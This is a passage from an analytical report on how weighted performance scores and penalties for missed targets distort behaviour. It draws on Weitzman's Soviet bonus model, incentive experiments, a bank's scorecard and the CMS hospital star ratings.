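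This margin is sensible if an unanswered ticket really costs the firm three times as much as an unused place, but wasteful if the two cost the same. At a capacity of 100, the desk can expect 4.0 unanswered tickets and 4.0 unused places a day, compared with 1.5 and 8.2 at a capacity of 106.7. If the two cost the same, the higher capacity raises the true cost from 8.0 to 9.7 but lowers the penalty in the manager's score from 16.0 to 12.7.

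### Promising less

An agent that sets its own target can get a safety margin by promising less. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses a bonus scheme that Soviet planners began to introduce in 1971. Under the older system, planners set each enterprise a target and paid a bonus for meeting it. Managers had reason to understate what they could produce to get an easier target. They also had reason to hold back output to avoid beating the target by a conspicuous margin, because planners used this year's performance to set next year's target.

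The new scheme let managers choose. Planners announced a tentative target ȳ and a bonus B̄ for meeting it, and the manager then promised an output ŷ, which could be higher or lower. Each extra unit promised added β to the planned bonus. When actual output y was known, each unit above the promise earned α and each unit below it cost γ:

$$B = \bar B + \beta(\hat y - \bar y) + \begin{cases} \alpha(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ -\gamma(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

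The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. A manager who knows exactly how much the enterprise can produce then does best to promise that amount. If the manager promises one unit too few, they earn α on that unit instead of β, and if they promise one unit too many, they gain β but lose γ.

With uncertain output, promising one more unit gains β − α if output reaches the promise and loses γ − β if it falls short. The manager should raise the promise until these balance, which happens when

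$$P(\text{shortfall}) = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β, and α at least 30% below it. With α, β and γ at 0.7, 1 and 1.3, the manager promises the median output, which leaves a 0.5 chance of a shortfall. Raising γ to 1.9 cuts that chance to 0.25. If output has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the promise falls from 100 to 93.3, the same margin of 6.7 units as at the desk. The ratio (γ − β)/(β − α) plays the role of λ in this scheme. With γ at 1.9 the ratio is 3, although a missing unit costs less than twice what a promised unit earns.

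Weitzman shows that risk-averse managers promise less than the formula implies. Effort can also change the result. If a manager can make up a missing unit through extra work that feels as unpleasant as losing γ′ from the bonus, and γ′ is less than the official penalty γ, the manager will make up every shortfall and γ′ will replace γ in the formula. Raising γ further then has no effect on the promise.

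The formula covers a single period. Weitzman expected managers to still fear that a good year would bring higher targets, but less than before because the new scheme fixed targets further ahead. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model: Comment*, extended the analysis to two periods and several objectives. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides, which are weak evidence about a whole economy, that the scheme failed in practice because planners did raise later targets.

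### Penalties on top of conflicting weights

An adviser who is exactly on target for both speed and care could work in a way that improves care but reduces speed. The firm would gain 2 from the better care and lose 1 from the lower speed. But the manager has set the weight on care at half its proper value, so the improvement adds only 1 to her score. Speed would also fall below its target, where each lost unit counts three times as much, so the drop deducts 3. The next table separates the effects of the two errors, the halved weight and the tripled penalty.

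| How the change is scored | Gain in care | Loss of speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the firm | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Weight on care too low, λ = 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct weights, λ = 3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Weight on care too low, λ = 3 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

The adviser refuses a change that would help the firm. Correcting only the weight would not alter her decision, because the penalty alone makes the change unattractive. Removing only the penalty would leave her indifferent, so the manager has to fix both.

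Penalties for missing a target also make weights less useful for steering behaviour. Suppose each indicator adds its weight to the score for every unit above target and subtracts three times its weight for every unit below. An adviser who is on both targets will give up a unit of speed for a unit of care only if care's weight is more than three times speed's, and will give up care for speed only if speed's weight is more than three times care's. She therefore stays where she is for any weight on speed between 0.25 and 0.75. In the last section, an adviser with eight hours to divide moved the whole day from care to speed as soon as the weight on speed passed 0.5. Here, raising that weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would not change what she does.

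The weights matter again if there isn't enough time to meet both targets. Suppose each target takes five hours of work and the adviser has eight. With weights of 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on care, she does best to spend five hours on speed and three on care. A sixth hour of speed would earn 0.55 on speed and lose 1.35 on care. The small difference in weights puts the entire shortfall on care, and swapping the weights would move it to speed.

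Adding indicators gives an agent more ways to fail. An agent that meets each of ten independent indicators 95% of the time meets all ten only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so the chance of at least one penalty is 40%. Correlation can lower that chance to 5%, if all the misses happen together, or raise it to 50%, if no two ever coincide, which is more likely when the indicators conflict.

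Ten separate penalties add up, so for a risk-neutral agent the best margin on each indicator is the same as if it were the only one. A veto, where missing any one indicator fails the whole job, is much harsher. To keep the chance of a veto at 5%, an agent with ten independent indicators has to meet each of them 99.5% of the time. With normally distributed results, this means aiming about 2.6 standard deviations above each pass mark, compared with 1.6 for a single indicator. If a job earns 1 point when it passes all ten checks and loses 3 otherwise, the agent needs a 75% chance of passing to break even, so an agent with a 60% chance may decide not to try.

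A single failure can also count twice. If the reply that caused a complaint also lowers the adviser's daily grade by 0.1, the desk's formula takes off another point. The adviser then loses 4 points instead of the 3 the manager set, and should refuse any ticket with less than an 80% chance of success.

### What agents do to avoid a penalty

Refusing hard cases harms the people who bring them. It also makes performance look better by raising the success rate on the remaining cases, as the first table shows, so a manager can detect the practice only by counting refusals and checking what happened to those customers.

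Buffering means keeping a reserve against failure, through spare capacity, low promises or generous deadlines. An adviser who expects to solve a problem in two days might tell the customer four. The work still gets done, but with idle time or slower service. A manager may find it hard to tell a reserve from a realistic plan, because only the adviser knows how long the work should take.

Bunching occurs when the penalty depends on crossing a threshold. If the desk deducts three points for any first reply that takes longer than an hour, an adviser will put other work aside for a ticket that has waited 55 minutes. A ticket that has waited 65 minutes has already lost the desk three points, so the adviser can leave it until the evening. The records would contain a cluster of replies just inside the hour and then a few very late ones. Such a cluster might come from real effort or from altered times,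 and the distribution alone isn't enough to tell which.

An adviser who relabels a failure moves it to a category that carries no penalty, for example by recording a complaint as a product suggestion. One who conceals it keeps it out of the records, perhaps by persuading the customer to write to her directly. Neither practice improves the customer's service. An auditor can find relabelled complaints by rereading the tickets, but needs another source, such as a customer survey, to find concealed ones.

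An adviser's choice of response depends on what she would lose by each one. Suppose that hiding a complaint takes effort and risk worth 2 points. At λ = 1 she has no reason to hide anything. At λ = 3 hiding a complaint reduces her loss on a failed ticket from 3 points to 2, so she hides every one and recorded complaints drop to zero. Her threshold for taking a ticket also falls from 0.75 to 0.67, so she takes riskier tickets than she would if she couldn't hide complaints. Raising the penalty to 9 would make no difference, for the same reason that a heavier γ stops mattering once a Soviet manager loses less by making up a shortfall than by accepting the penalty.

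If complaints fall after a manager increases the penalty, she can't conclude from the fall alone that work has improved, because more refusals and more concealment also reduce the count.

### When failures really are worse

Many failures do more harm than a success does good, and a rule that treated them equally would encourage recklessness. Let H be the true harm of a failure divided by the true benefit of a success. If passing a case on is harmless, the best threshold for the firm is H/(1+H), and a penalty ratio equal to H produces that threshold. With H = 3, the ticket with a 0.7 chance of success has a true value of −0.2, so the adviser is right to refuse it and there is no distortion.

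Behaviour is distorted when λ is either higher or lower than H. With λ = 1 and H = 3, advisers would take tickets with chances of success between 0.5 and 0.75 and do more harm than good. Weitzman similarly concludes that the rates in the Soviet scheme should be proportional to the social value of a promised unit (β), the social value of an unexpected unit (α) and the social cost of being caught one unit short (γ). A manager who maximises the bonus will then choose the promise that is best for society. The proper γ is probably high for raw materials and basic intermediate goods, because one missing delivery disrupts later stages of production. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

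To set λ equal to H, a designer has to know H, which varies from case to case. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harms, but consider this impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. At the desk, a wrong answer about an invoice might have H = 1 and a wrong answer about deleting an account might have H = 9. One penalty of λ = 3 for both is too high for invoices and too low for deletions. An adviser would refuse an invoice question with a 0.7 chance of success, although answering it is worth +0.4 to the firm. She would accept a deletion question with a 0.8 chance, which scores +0.2 but is worth −1.0 to the firm. Separate penalties for the two kinds of ticket would solve this, as long as advisers couldn't choose which kind to record.

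Handing a case over also costs the firm money, which the score may leave out. If each hand-over costs as much as a clean ticket earns, and H is 3, the right threshold is 0.5. In that case, a score with λ = 3 and no charge for hand-overs makes advisers too cautious, even though the penalty matches the harm.

Under-reporting and overconfidence can also justify a λ above H. If customers report only one failure in three, a penalty of 3 for each reported failure averages 1 for each actual failure, which is correct when H = 1. Advisers who overestimate every ticket's chance of success by 0.1 will, at λ = 1, take tickets with a true chance as low as 0.4. Raising λ to 1.5 moves the threshold for their estimates to 0.6, so they take only tickets whose true chance is above 0.5. To judge whether a high penalty ratio distorts behaviour, one therefore also needs to know the harm a failure does, the chance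 of detecting it, the loss from abstaining and how well the agents judge their own chances.

### Loss aversion

The results above assume an agent that values every point equally and maximises the expected total. They don't depend on loss aversion, the common tendency of people to dislike losing something more than they like gaining the same amount, so they would also hold for a computer program with no feelings about losses.

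Loss aversion makes the effects stronger. An adviser who feels each lost point twice as much as each gained one acts as if λ were 2 when it is 1, and refuses tickets below 0.67. When λ is 3, she acts as if it were 6 and refuses tickets below 0.86. Risk aversion is a different trait, because it affects choices even when every outcome is a gain.

How a manager describes the pay can matter to a loss-averse adviser. If the manager adds 4 points to every outcome, a clean ticket pays 5, a hand-over 4 and a complaint 1. The differences between outcomes don't change, so neither does the behaviour of an adviser who maximises the expected total. A loss-averse adviser who sees all three payments as gains will apply the ordinary threshold of 0.75, but one who has come to see 4 points as normal pay will still feel a complaint as a loss and apply 0.86. To detect loss aversion at λ = 3, an experimenter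 would have to look at tickets with chances of success between 0.75 and 0.86, because both kinds of adviser refuse tickets below that range and accept tickets above it.

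## Experiments with people paid on several measures

The theory of weights predicts that people will neglect any part of their work that doesn't affect their pay, and the theory of penalties predicts that they will avoid some risks they ought to take. Experimenters have tested the two predictions separately, mostly with students choosing numbers on a screen but also with workers in factories and teachers in schools.

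### When one task goes unpaid

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the most realistic test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, carried out in five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The researchers offered an output bonus to 126 workers who packed clocks and alarm devices or did similar light work. The factories inspected at most 5% of the items and did not record who had made them, so careless workers were unlikely to be caught. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item, and the workers did not know that they were in an experiment.

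After a period on normal pay, each worker spent one round with the bonus and one with only a letter of encouragement, in random order. A round usually lasted a day. Workers earned the bonus for every item beyond an hourly target, which was on average 24% above normal output. The bonus added roughly 40% to base pay.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The plain averages show a smaller increase in defects, from 1.2% with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus. The 72.4% estimate comes from a regression that compares workers with their own records and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers first added a tiny amount to every rate. They report that their results hold for other amounts.

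Output net of defects still rose. If an item can have only one defect, 100 items made under the letter contain 1.2 defects and 116 made under the bonus contain about 1.9. The firm gets 16 more items and 0.7 more defects. Before counting the cost of the bonus, the firm loses only if a defect costs it as much as 24 good items are worth, which is possible for an alarm but unlikely for a wall clock.

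Almost all the damage to quality came from workers on an hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who earned a piece rate (a payment for each item) raised their output by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working near their limit. In the version they published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also found a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. However, the firms chose which factories paid which kind of wage, so other differences between the factories may have contributed.

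It probably mattered that nobody could trace a defect to the worker who made it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which referees for an economics journal were paid to send in their reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

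A manager who can see both tasks but can write only one into a contract can also offer a discretionary bonus. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tested this under hard conditions, pairing strangers who dealt with each other only once. The 33 employers and 33 employees, all students, changed partners in each of ten rounds. An employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit was ten times the product of the two. Twelve units of effort therefore earned 360 tokens if split evenly, but only 200 if split ten and two.

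Employers could either offer a piece rate on the first task or pay a fixed wage and announce a bonus. They decided whether to pay the bonus after seeing the employee's effort on both tasks. Under piece rates, employees put an average of 8.95 into the paid task and 2.75 into the unpaid one, and by the last two rounds they put only the minimum of 1 into the unpaid task. Total effort was about the same under bonus contracts (12.05, compared with 11.70 under piece rates), but employees divided it evenly between the tasks. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens from a bonus contract and 67 from a piece rate.

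The employers' bonuses worked much like an unwritten composite target. In Fehr and Schmidt's regression, each extra unit of total effort added about 12 tokens to the bonus, and each unit of difference between the two tasks reduced it by about 25. An employee who started from an even split and moved one unit of effort from one task to the other widened the difference by two and so lost about 50 tokens.

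Some of the trust was misplaced. In 45 of the 175 cases where an employee put in a total effort of ten or more, the employer paid no bonus, and in a quarter of the accepted bonus contracts the employee did the minimum on both tasks. The comparison between contracts is also weaker than it would be under random assignment, because employers chose the contract themselves. They offered the bonus in 267 of 330 cases, so the piece-rate results come from only 56 accepted contracts. Employers also saw exactly how much effort went into each task, whereas the support desk's manager has only a reviewer's grade for care.

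### Varying the gap between score and goal

In Baker's model, the damage depends on the angle between the score's weights and the employer's interests. Nuño-Ledesma varied this angle directly in *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (2025). The design and figures below come from a 2020 draft, *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, which he marked as preliminary, so the published figures may differ.

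The draft describes an experiment in which 88 students at an American university chose how much effort to put into two tasks, A and B, while a computer played the employer. For half of them the angle was 17.1°, a mild misalignment, and for the other half it was 70.8°, a severe one. In the severe case, each unit of effort on A added 10 points to the score and 8 to quality, while each unit on B added 2 to the score and 58 to quality. Every student worked 16 rounds at the pay rate best for their own angle and 16 at the rate best for the other angle.

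| Misalignment | Pay per point of score | Predicted effort (A, B) | Average effort chosen (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5.47 (best rate) | 16.4, 21.9 | 17.3, 20.7 |
| Mild | 1.88 | 5.7, 7.5 | 8.5, 10.0 |
| Severe | 1.88 (best rate) | 18.8, 3.8 | 19.2, 5.4 |
| Severe | 5.47 | 54.7, 10.9 | 50.2, 13.3 |

Under severe misalignment, a unit of B added seven times as much to quality as a unit of A, yet students put over three times as much effort into A. When the rate of pay almost tripled, they put more effort into both, but the ratio between the two stayed almost the same, as Baker's model implies.

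The stronger pay raised quality by about 705 points, because students also did more of B, but the employer's profit fell by 430 points because pay rose by more than quality did. Under mild misalignment, the rate that was too low reduced profit by only 89 points, compared with the 161 predicted by the theory. An employer who isn't sure how well a score matches the goal therefore has a reason to err towards weak incentives.

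The students had an on-screen calculator that showed the consequences of any pair of efforts for themselves and the employer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will follow a distorted score when they know the formula and can work out what it pays. It does not show how quickly employees would learn what the score rewards in a job where nobody shows them the formula.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

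The people in these experiments neglected quality because something else paid better. Surrogation is a different problem, in which people come to treat a measure as the goal itself. An adviser at the desk might start to believe that a grade of 9 is good service, and keep polishing replies for the reviewer even after the manager has stopped paying for grades. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this, because the adviser is no longer weighing the grade against anything else.

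In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler examined how pay affects surrogation, the habit of treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. Participants played managers and were paid according to measures of a company's strategy. Those paid on several measures were less prone to surrogation than those paid on one, which is evidence in favour of composite targets. A plausible reason is that two measures of the same thing sometimes disagree, and a person who notices the disagreement has to think about what both are supposed to measure.

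The measures in that comparison all tracked a single goal, whereas speed and care are two goals. The result therefore supports adding a customer survey to the reviewer's grade as a second measure of care, but it is of little help in deciding how much care to trade for speed.

### The same pay in different words

A penalty can affect people because it changes what they earn from each outcome, which moves Chow's threshold, or merely because part of their earnings is described as a loss. To isolate the effect of the description, an experimenter has to change the wording while keeping every payment the same.

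*Bonus versus Penalty* (Hannan, Hoffman and Moser, 2005) compared people's effort when the same pay was described as including a bonus or a penalty. According to IZA World of Labor, which publishes research reviews for policymakers, 68 MBA students acted as employees and each chose a level of effort. Effort cost them money but made the firm more likely to reach a production target. One group had a salary of $20 and a $10 bonus if the firm reached the target. The other had a salary of $30 and a $10 penalty if it didn't. Students in both groups therefore got $30 for success and $20 for failure, before the cost of effort. Average effort was 57% of the maximum with the bonus wording and 74% with the penalty wording.

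Hannan and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, since participants expected to mind paying the penalty more than missing the bonus. They also found that participants thought the bonus contract was fairer, and that those who thought their contract fair worked harder. This partly offset the effect of loss aversion, which was larger.

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. The table shows the advantage of the penalty wording in five studies reviewed by IZA World of Labor, starting with the study of MBA students.

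| Participants | Task | Advantage of the penalty wording |
|---|---|---|
| 68 MBA students | Choosing a level of effort | 17 percentage points of maximum effort |
| 131 people in Burkina Faso | Spell-checking exam papers | 3 percentage points more errors found |
| 228 students in Canada | Spell-checking exam papers | 3 percentage points more errors found |
| 83 students | Working towards a T-shirt | 7 percentage points in productivity |
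| Workers at a Chinese electronics firm | Their normal job, over four weeks | About 1% in productivity |

In *Bonus versus penalty*, De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues found no effect, whether participants knew during the task that they had reached the target or learned it only at the end. One possible explanation is that people react to giving up something they already have, and that wording alone does little. *Penalty contracts* reports an experiment in which the penalty version raised effort when participants received the cash at the start, but not significantly when they only read about it. The students who worked for a T-shirt fit this explanation, because those in the penalty group had the shirt from the beginning. An experiment in nine American schools also fits. Teachers who received $4,000 in advance and had to repay it if results were poor raised their pupils' test scores, while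 teachers who could earn the same money at the end of the year did not. The MBA students, who showed the largest effect, chose effort as a number and paid for it in dollars, which may not resemble doing tiring work.

Fear of a loss can lead people to overstate their results as well as to work harder. In another experiment that IZA World of Labor describes, 259 students searched tables of figures for pairs of numbers that added up to ten. The bonus group received €1.50 for each table they solved, while the penalty group received €30 in advance and returned what they had not earned. When the experimenters checked the answers, the penalty group did about 2% better, which was not statistically significant. When the students marked their own work and then shredded it, the penalty group reported 76% more solved tables than the bonus group. Both groups gained the same amount from each false claim,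 so the difference must have come from how they saw the money.

The finance magazine CFO reports a similar finding by the researcher Nichol, whose participants took a test and reported their own results. Twice as many people lied under the penalty wording, and they exaggerated more. Nichol suggested that people facing a penalty try at least as hard as others before lying. In both experiments, a manager who saw only the reported scores would have concluded that the penalty motivated people very well.

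### Penalties that change the pay

Negative marking in exams changes the payoff from guessing. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave multiple-choice questions to 406 men and women in the Boston area and varied the deduction for a wrong answer. With no deduction, everyone answered every question, as expected when a guess can't lower the score. With a deduction, some people skipped questions, and women answered significantly fewer than men. Men and women knew the material equally well and were equally confident, and differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge.

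A deduction can therefore cause more caution than it justifies. On the American SAT before 2015, for example, a typical question had five options, and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point. The penalty ratio was 0.25 and the threshold was 20%, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right. Anyone who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of guessing correctly and would gain 0.06 points on average by guessing. Someone who left the question blank gave up that gain for a reason unrelated to knowledge. The score then depends partly on willingness to guess, even if the examiner wants to measure only knowledge.

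Baldiga's penalty was also small, so her experiment does not show how people behave when a failure loses them three or nine times what a success earns. Larger penalties would raise the threshold for answering and make more of the skipping rational. An experimenter would then need to know how sure people were of each answer to tell justified caution from excessive caution.

A scoring rule can have the same effect without deducting marks. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 maths tests in which a wrong answer always scored zero. A blank also scored zero on half of the questions but scored one on the other half, where a pupil who answered wrongly missed out on the mark that a blank would have earned. If a right answer earned five marks, for example, a pupil would do best to leave such a question blank unless the chance of being right was above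 20%. As the title indicates, the girls were more inclined than the boys to play safe.

Someone designing a score can rely more on changing the payoffs than on changing the wording. In Baldiga's experiment, nobody skipped a question under one set of payoffs, but some people did under the other. The effect of wording ranged from large to none.

### Conflicting measures with a real penalty

None of these experiments combines conflicting measures with a penalty that changes the payoffs. In Fehr and Schmidt's experiment, employers could withhold a bonus but could not fine anyone. Students in Nuño-Ledesma's experiment faced a badly weighted score with no extra penalty for falling short. Participants in Baldiga's experiment faced a real penalty, but on a single measure.

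A few studies come closer to the desk's formula. One that economists have long cited looked at a company that paid its workers for each car windscreen they fitted and made them refit faulty ones at their own cost. That rule also combined a reward for speed with a penalty for bad work, but the study compared piece rates with hourly wages, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

An IZA World of Labor review describes an experiment with spell-checkers in which one of the exam papers came with a bribe and a request to find few mistakes. People whose contracts contained both bonuses and penalties were more likely to take the bribe than people whose contracts had only one or the other, and they found fewer mistakes. The review also warns that penalty contracts may reduce effort on tasks the contract doesn't cover. Its evidence again concerns how employers describe the pay.

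A direct test would need at least four groups doing the same two tasks, one for each combination of correct or incorrect weights, with or without a triple charge for missing a target. The theory predicts that when the weights are moderately wrong, people who can just meet both targets will keep meeting both under the triple charge, but will shift effort to the overweighted task without it.

The experimenters also decided which responses were possible. The MBA students could only work more or less, and Baldiga's participants could only answer or skip, so neither group could pass a hard case to a colleague or negotiate an easier target. Most participants had little money at stake and only an hour or two to learn the rules. A pair in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment could earn at most €8.50 in a round, and Nuño-Ledesma's students took home about $24 on average. The Chinese factory bonus was large,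 but it lasted about a day, and the workers knew it was temporary. An employee who is scored for years has far more time to learn which customers to avoid and which failures nobody records.

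## Field studies of hospitals, a bank and local governments

Field studies follow people who have been scored for years and whose pay or career depends on the score. The weights and penalties these people face are not randomly assigned, so researchers need another way to judge what would have happened under a different rule.

### A bank that left the weights to supervisors

Employers in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment did better with discretionary bonuses than with a piece rate. A large retail bank gave its supervisors similar discretion over branch managers' bonuses, but the plan worked out badly. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) examines several years of the plan. The bank's balanced scorecard included measures of financial results, customer service and strategy execution, but there was no formula for combining them, so each supervisor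 decided how much each measure should count.

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer had no nominal weights, so they inferred the weights from the supervisors' decisions. According to a summary by James Martin, an accounting professor, financial measures counted for more than non-financial ones, and measures with a target counted for more than measures without. Supervisors did not favour the non-financial measures that best predict later financial results, although economic theory suggests they should. They also ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered factors that were not on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Branch managers complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula that rewarded only revenue.

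When criteria shift, employees can't work out how much one measure is worth relative to another. With fixed weights, an adviser at the support desk can calculate that a grade point is worth ten tickets. If the manager counted mostly tickets one quarter and mostly grades the next, without warning, the adviser could only guess which to work on, or try to stay on good terms with the manager.

The supervisors may have had better reasons than the complaints suggest. Discretion lets a supervisor disregard a measure that has become misleading, for example when building works outside a branch drive customers away. A measure can also predict a branch's profits without revealing much about its manager. For example, customers might be satisfied, and profits likely to grow, because the branch is in a prosperous suburb. So the awards alone can't show that the supervisors judged badly. They also can't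 show whether customers got worse service, because the study compares the weights on different measures within a single plan.

In a broader comparison, *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms with balanced scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but that the scorecards had almost no association with economic performance. This is a correlation, and struggling firms may be more likely to adopt a scorecard, which would hide any benefit.

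### Hospital stars with weights set by a statistical model

The bank's weights changed because supervisors changed their minds. A statistical model set the weights in the American hospital star ratings, but they still changed in ways hospitals could not foresee.

The ratings come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Since July 2016, CMS has given most American hospitals between one and five stars. It originally sorted the measures into seven groups, including mortality, readmissions and safety of care, and gave each group a fixed weight. Safety of care, which covers infections and complications, had a weight of 22%. Within each group, CMS used the model to weight the individual measures.

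Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, explains how this worked. The model assumes that every hospital has one hidden level of quality, f, for each group, and that this drives its results on all the group's measures:

$$y_i = \nu_i + \delta_i f + \varepsilon_i$$

Here y_i is the hospital's result on measure i, ν_i is the average result and ε_i is random noise. The loading, δ_i, describes how closely the measure follows the hidden quality, f. When the measures are standardised, each loading is the measure's correlation with f. Because f can't be observed, the loadings are estimated from the correlations between the measures.

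In the basic version of the model, which leaves out differences in patient numbers, the weight on a measure is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta_i}{1-\delta_i^2}$$

This fraction grows very quickly as the loading approaches 1. Suppose one of eight safety measures has a loading of 0.9 and the other seven have loadings of 0.1. The fraction is 4.74 for the first measure and 0.10 for each of the others, so the first gets 87% of the group's weight. It gets this much because, in the model, it is an almost perfect reading of quality and the others are mostly noise, not because the designer declared it more important.

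A hospital can be good at preventing infections and poor at replacing hips, so it may not have the single level of safety that would make this reasonable. Adelman notes that analysts usually want one factor to explain at least 70% to 90% of the variation in a group before they rely on it alone, and in most of the CMS groups the main factor explained only 20% to 40%.

He shows what can go wrong with four measures, A, B, C and D. A and B are correlated with each other, as are C and D, but the two pairs are uncorrelated. The model allows only one hidden quality, so it puts all the weight on the pair with the stronger correlation. If the correlation is 0.49 between A and B and 0.51 between C and D, then A and B get no weight. A tiny change in the national data can shift all the weight to A and B.

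A hospital might be one standard deviation above average on measures A and B and one below average on C and D. In a year when only A and B count, its average score is +1. It then improves on all four measures, to 1.2 above average on A and B and 0.5 below average on C and D. If only C and D now count, its average score falls to −0.5. With equal weights on all four measures, its score would have risen from 0 to 0.35.

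Something like this happened in 2018. In earlier releases, nearly all the weight in the safety group was on PSI-90, itself a composite of ten indicators such as sepsis after surgery and falls that break a hip. In the ratings that CMS prepared for July 2018, the weight shifted to complications from hip and knee replacements, which affect far fewer patients. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago fell from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. Rush's staff calculated that hip and knee complications made up 98% of a hospital's safety score, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Rush University Medical Center*. At a group weight of 22%, this one measure would supply about 21.6% of the overall score, leaving 0.4% for the other seven safety measures together. (Becker's dates the shift to the release of December 2017, but Adelman's own calculations for that release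 still put nearly all the weight on PSI-90.)

HFMA, an association for health-care finance managers, quotes a hospital representative named Foster, who had also seen other hospitals lose two or more stars when their data had not changed. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had raised questions about the ratings. Its *CMS will not update overall hospital star ratings in July* (2018) reports that CMS then postponed the release to analyse how changes to some measures had affected the ratings.

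CMS instead attributed the falls to a change in how it calculated PSI-90. An official remarked that updating a measure will naturally change hospitals' performance on it and hence their ratings. This explanation is compatible with the one based on shifting weights, because the new calculation could have changed PSI-90's correlations with the other measures and so caused the weights to shift. Foster suspected a simple mistake, such as an arithmetical or data-entry error, but Adelman's examples show that the falls could have happened without one.

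Vizient, a company that works for hospitals and so has an interest in the matter, also pointed out that some safety measures had negative loadings. A hospital that did better on these measures got a lower score. Adelman agrees that this can happen if the model allows negative loadings.

Healthcare Economist's *A critique of hospital star ratings* (2021) offers a possible defence of the heavy weight on PSI-90: it may have been what distinguished hospitals, if they were similar on everything else. However, CMS standardised the measures before applying the model, so they all had the same spread. PSI-90 therefore got its weight from its correlations, not from larger differences between hospitals. The defence also can't explain why a different measure became dominant in 2018.

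To see how much the model's weights mattered, Adelman rescored 3,692 hospitals, giving each the weights most favourable to it within limits that reflected the number of patients each measure affects. About 71% of the hospitals stayed in the same fifth of the ranking, and only 66 moved by two fifths or more. Nearly half of the critical access hospitals, which are very small and rural, moved to a different fifth, compared with about a quarter of the other hospitals. No critical access hospital reported PSI-90. If such a hospital reported only its rate of infection with the bacterium *C. difficile*, which had a loading of 0.01, the official method gave it a safety score close to average whatever the rate was.

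Adelman's method did not make the rankings more stable from year to year. Between October 2016 and December 2017, about 45% of hospitals stayed in the same fifth under the official method and about 44% under his. The weight on safety had not yet changed during that period, so ordinary changes in the data were enough to move more than half of hospitals to a different fifth. A change in rating is therefore weak evidence that the weights changed, unless somebody checks the weights, as happened in 2018.

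CMS (2020) later announced that a simple average of the measures would replace the model and that the seven groups would become five. Slides for hospitals from Quality Reporting Center (2021) explain that all the measures a hospital reports in a group now count equally. According to Healthcare Economist, equal weights might be statistically worse but easier for hospitals to understand.

Even with equal weighting, a measure's weight depends on how many measures the hospital reports. Each safety measure has a nominal weight of 2.75% for a hospital with results on all eight, but 7.3% for one with results on only three. Even after the change, one hospital told CMS that its rating had dropped from four stars to three although its percentages had stayed the same, according to a Quality Reporting Center summary of questions. CMS replied that it had refreshed all the scores, added and removed measures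 and changed the method.

About 53% of hospitals kept their 2025 star rating in 2026, while 29% went up and 18% went down, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026). Ratings change partly because they are relative, so a hospital that performs as well as before can lose a star if its peers improve.

The 2026 method also contains a new kind of penalty. CMS was concerned that a hospital could get five stars with poor safety results, so it set a maximum of four stars for hospitals that report at least three safety measures and are in the lowest quarter for safety. The cap affected 15 of 3,203 hospitals. From 2027, hospitals in the lowest quarter will automatically lose a star, according to *CMS Empowers Patients and Boosts Transparency by Modernizing Hospital Payments*, from the US health department (HHS). CMS estimates from 2024 data, reported in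 Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*, show that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the automatic deduction would have lowered those of 459, or 16%.

A hospital just inside the lowest quarter will then have one star fewer than an almost identical hospital just outside it. Some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however safe hospitals become. The Yale team that develops the ratings for CMS acknowledges that the cap can lower the rating of a hospital whose overall performance has improved, but argues that avoiding harm to patients comes first.

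All this evidence is about the score, and finding out whether a score changes care requires data on what happened to patients. Adelman argues, plausibly, that administrators who can't predict the weights can't know where to direct their efforts, but he did not measure whether any hospital treated patients differently.

### The penalty for readmissions

Medicare's penalties for readmissions, which are returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge, led to such an investigation. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012, at first for patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital with more readmissions than Medicare expects for patients like its own loses a percentage of its Medicare payments for all inpatients, but one with fewer gets no bonus. The maximum deduction was 1% in the first year and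 3% from the third year.
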